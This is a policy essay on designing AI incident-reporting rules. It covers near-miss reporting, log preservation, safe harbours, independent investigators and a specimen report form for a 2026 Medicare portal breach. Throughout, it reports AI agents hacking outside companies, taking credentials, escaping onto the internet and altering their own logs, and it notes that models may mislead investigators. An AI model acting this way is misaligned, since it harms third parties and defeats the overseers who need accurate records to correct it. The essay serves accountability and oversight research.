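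Australia is planning its own rules after the Medicare breach. Its position differs from California's because the developer and its logs were in another country, so a duty to report will be worth little unless Australia can also obtain the records behind the report.

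## Proposals for a fuller record of AI incidents

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI breakout had clearly met the American state laws' definition of a critical safety incident by the end of November 2026. Developers still largely decided for themselves what to disclose. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

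The think tank GovAI has the broadest set of remedies. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, asks lawmakers to:

- make developers report near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases
- make it easier to establish whose agent did something
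- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out a *safe harbour*, a promise of reduced or no penalty for companies that report early and fully
- check that developers fix what failed, and share the lessons across the industry.

### Near misses and the fear of too many reports

Requiring companies to report near misses could produce many trivial reports, but the volume may be manageable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine other industries, counts near misses as incidents. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. At that ratio, if AI developers caused 20 harmful incidents a year, there would be 6,000 near misses, fewer than the number of reports NASA's aviation scheme usually receives in a month.

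The ratio is uncertain, though. The same summary cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events injured nobody, which is fewer than five harmless events for each harmful one. The number of reports depends mostly on how minor an event can be and still count, and in AI the range is enormous. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, its first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and no regulator would want those. But one official could read 44 reports in a week, and that is how many incidents the evaluator METR documented in a May 2026 report on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

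US federal agencies have suggested what should count as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By these definitions, the message boards that OpenAI's agents built in May were probably an incident, and the failed attempt to get data from Australia's health institute was at least a near miss.

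A law would need to change this wording. "Significant" leaves the company to decide what counts, and the agencies list severity scoring as future work. They also exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A company unsure why its agent misbehaved would have a reason to blame an attacker, so a law should cover misbehavior whether or not an attacker caused it.

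Aviation rules leave less room for judgement because they name the events that must be reported. An AI rule could require a separate report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, uses a credential nobody gave it, alters its own logs, or sends a public authority something it should not have sent. For lesser events that staff have confirmed, a quarterly count by type would probably be enough, as long as the regulator published it. The FDA's unpublished summaries show the risk of keeping such counts private. There are so few frontier developers that the fear of too many reports does not seem a good reason to leave out near misses.

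### Models in training and testing

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, the state's AI safety law, to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI did not support the law until after the governor had signed it.

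The word "could" makes this fairly broad, because no actual harm is required. But the focus on third parties' confidential information would exclude Anthropic's false homicide tip and visa applications. It would also exclude most of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, when the agents were mainly misusing OpenAI's systems. OpenAI published its account of those warnings five days after making the request.

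In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, thinks the extra costs could benefit OpenAI by creating a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, writing that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs.

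SB 53 applies only to developers that train very large models, and they can afford to report incidents. Monitoring is more expensive than reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. But a duty to report without a duty to monitor would favour companies that do not monitor their systems, just as NHTSA's order favours carmakers that collect no crash data. Lawmakers who want to protect newer developers could scale the monitoring requirement to the size of the training run.

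The Gemini case also raises the question of who should report when an outside lab runs the test. If both the lab and the developer had to report, the regulator could compare their accounts.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session. Three months later, Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition as narrow.

### Open models and smaller deployers

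Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer never sees the logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Regulators would not learn of such a worm through any law that requires frontier developers to report incidents.

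Matias and Zhang want New York to judge risk by how autonomous an agent is, what tools it has and where people use it, instead of by the computing power used to train it. They would also extend reporting to the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that deploys the agent.

The fear of a flood of reports is most justified for small deployers. People have deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and a dentist whose booking agent emails the wrong patients has no compliance department to report it. Matias and Zhang propose making reporting less burdensome. The division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as future work.

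A regulator could start with deployers whose agents can move money, run code or handle health records, and require them to report only a short list of named events. This would not capture deliberate attacks, such as someone releasing a worm on purpose, because attackers will not report themselves, so the regulator needs reports from victims for those cases.

### Preserved logs and identifiable agents

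LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. The voluntary federal practices go further. According to Hoefer, they call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. GovAI wants the law to specify the data.

Developers could probably afford to store the logs, despite their size. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for incidents this autumn, at a cost of about $500,000 a day. Storing that much would cost about $500,000 a month, at an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte per month. Privacy is a stronger objection than size, because customers tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles. The rule could therefore cover all logs from training, testing and internal use, but customers' logs only after the company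 detects an incident in them. Companies would then have fewer innocent explanations for a missing log, so a regulator could draw stronger conclusions when one is missing.

Victims may also be unable to tell whose agent attacked them. In July, Hugging Face could describe its intruder in detail but did not know whose it was. Developers could attach a signed label to their agents' internet traffic, but an agent that escapes and uses stolen accounts would probably send traffic without the label. It might work better for each developer to keep a searchable record of the servers, accounts and network addresses its agents have used, and to answer victims' queries within a day. The record would miss some of what an escaped agent did, but even a partial record could be useful, since one OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's files helped connect the two companies' investigations. If victims' reports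 could be reliably matched with developers' reports, a regulator could also use the overlap to estimate how many incidents appear in neither.

### Penalties or immunity

A candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

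A broad safe harbour could be unfair to victims. Services Australia, for example, might lose a claim against OpenAI just because OpenAI had reported the breach. Aviation's immunity is less unfair because it covers individual pilots, not airlines, and excludes accidents and crimes.

A rough calculation helps show how much protection a company would need. Suppose reporting an incident will cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it loses the $20 million and also pays a fine for concealment.

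| Maximum fine | Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Protection needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 10% | $2.1 million | More than $17.9 million |
| $1 million (California) | 50% | $10.5 million | More than $9.5 million |
| $600 million (EU, for a company with $20 billion in revenue) | 10% | $62 million | None |

The costs and probabilities are invented, and regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. But California could not make reporting worthwhile just by waiving its own fine, because that fine is small compared with the other costs. Raising the fine for concealment would help more, as would anything that makes discovery more likely, such as good records on the victim's side.

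If lawmakers want to offer companies some protection from lawsuits, they could borrow from the NTSB's rules. Courts hearing damages cases can consider the factual reports of NTSB investigators, but not the agency's conclusions about an accident. Lawmakers could similarly protect a company's own analysis of why an AI incident happened, while keeping the logs and dates available to victims. The company should lose this protection if it leaves out something important that it knew.

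### Confidential or public reports

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The security argument is strong while a flaw remains open but no longer applies once the flaw is fixed. If OpenAI had published its method of entering the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed the flaw, others could have used it. The commercial argument has no such time limit, and Tesla has relied on it to withhold years of crash narratives.

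Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information privately with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they have implemented or used the agreement. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would make it harder for a company to tell one state less than another, much as Cruise did with different regulators, but victims and researchers would still not see the reports.

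At a minimum, the public should be able to find out that a report exists, when it arrived and which incident it concerns. Outsiders could not establish even this much about any report on OpenAI's takeover of a German wiki. A better rule would list in advance which fields of a report are public, and let a company delay publishing a field only until a specific flaw is fixed.

Some information will remain secret, and METR's work suggests a way to handle it. In a 2025 pilot, METR checked that Anthropic's redactions from a risk report were justified. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called this a great way to publish such reports without leaking sensitive information.

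The other way is to disclose how much is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose this removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the conclusions, but they know how much of the supporting evidence they have not seen.

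### Invited investigators or legal powers

After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and whether particular training runs had reinforced them. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changed could give more certainty. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts.

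This would give outsiders access to a developer's most valuable secrets and might not reveal the cause. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no reliable scientific method exists to minimise the problem. Incidents should still be investigated, but because of this problem the models and logs should be preserved until better methods exist.

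METR's work for Anthropic shows that an invited reviewer can see evidence that a company's public report leaves out. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the estimate rose from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed the internal version, which contained examples that the public version did not.

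Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

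Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold each example, but together the omissions made its monitoring look better than it was. To its credit, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. But METR based the review solely on the internal report, which it could compare with the public version but not with the underlying logs. The public also learned that the withheld examples were worrying, but not what they were.

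Anthropic has since improved the terms. In October it began giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it heavily in the November assessment.

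In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not hold Anthropic to account because it was understaffed, not meaningfully independent, and dependent on access that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' access.

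METR's harsh review a month later suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But companies can still revoke an investigator's access, and only a law can solve that problem. The Institute for Law & AI argues that regulators should have rulemaking and investigative powers. Rulemaking powers would let an agency add a new kind of incident to the list without waiting for the legislature. With investigative powers, it could demand logs and question staff without the company's consent. The EU's AI Office has already used such powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a dissatisfied investigator who was there by invitation could only complain, if the terms allowed it.

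Regulators can be slow. NHTSA was still planning a permanent crash-reporting rule almost five years after its first order. Few regulators have staff who can interpret agents' logs, but they could hire people from groups such as METR, subject to the strict conflict-of-interest standards that Matias and Zhang recommend. Most importantly, the regulator, not the company, should choose the dates, questions and evidence. OpenAI's limits on the questions restricted the Hugging Face inquiry more than any lack of skill did, and the same three investigators could have learned much more without those limits.

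The regulator should also check the repairs, as GovAI recommends. OpenAI resumed testing two days after its July outage, and its agents soon got back onto the internet. Under the federal practices, companies should verify containment before restarting, and a rule could require somebody outside the team to do it. Developers will object to the delay, but in OpenAI's case even a few days of checking would have been worth it.

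### A specimen report on the Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 is a good test for a reporting form, because the company knew about it for weeks before the victim did. A form could have three stages:

| Stage | Deadline | Date for this breach |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, to the regulator and the victim | 72 hours after any employee or contractor sees evidence of the incident | 15 August, if nobody saw evidence before 12 August |
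| Full report | 30 days after the first notice | 14 September |
| Correction | 5 days after the company learns that an answer is wrong or incomplete | Unknown, because OpenAI has not said when it learned about the stolen credentials |

New York and Illinois already use a 72-hour reporting deadline. The 72 hours start when any employee learns of the incident, because at both Cruise and OpenAI, some staff knew important facts well before the people handling the response did. The first notice needs only five short answers, so the company does not have to understand the incident before reporting it.

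The right-hand column below gives the answers available to the public.

| Stage | Field | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 1. A named contact who can answer technical questions | Not public |
| First notice | 2. When the incident began and ended | Agent got in on 19 June between about 4 and 5 a.m., Australian time |
| First notice | 3. When the first alert fired, and when a person first saw evidence | Security team had a record by 12 August, earlier history not public |
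| First notice | 4. Which outside systems the agent reached, and when the company told their owners | Services Australia's portal, 10 September |
| First notice | 5. What the agent did, including failed attempts | Ran commands, took files and credentials, wrote files. Had already failed to get non-public data from the health institute |
| Full report | 6. Model and version, whether it was on the market, and which safeguards were off | Experimental model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products |
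| Full report | 7. The task and exact instructions | Find government spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria, exact wording not public |
| Full report | 8. How many agents took part, how many logs exist, how many the company examined and how it chose them | Not public |
| Full report | 9. Related alerts, staff warnings and similar incidents in the past 12 months | Models accessed three other Australian agencies' websites in June, internal warnings not public |
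| Full report | 10. Cause, repair, and who outside the team tested the repair | No independent account |
| Full report | 11. What the public version leaves out, and why | Agent's logs, still unreleased in early October |
| Correction | 12. Old answer, new answer, and when the company learned of the error | "No evidence" of access to credentials became an admission that the model took some, date not public |

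Companies would have to answer every field, even if only with "none" or "not yet known". If field 9 asks about staff warnings and a company writes "none" while its executives have one in their inboxes, what would have been an omission becomes a false statement, which the law can punish.

From the first sighting, the company would also have to keep the following for five years, the period in the EU's voluntary code:

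- complete transcripts from the whole run, and from any other agent that exchanged messages with those in it
- network logs, with the accounts, credentials and addresses the agents used
- security alerts, on-call notes, and records of which staff opened which files
- the model as it ran, with its instructions and test environment
- every version of the report.

It would have to store copies where the agents could not reach them, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own logs in July.

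With these deadlines, Services Australia would have heard about the breach at least 26 days earlier than it did. To make companies find breaches sooner, the regulator could also require them to sign a quarterly statement of how many incidents they had found, even if there were none, and what share of their logs they had searched. A company that had found no incidents after searching 2% of its logs would have to report both figures.
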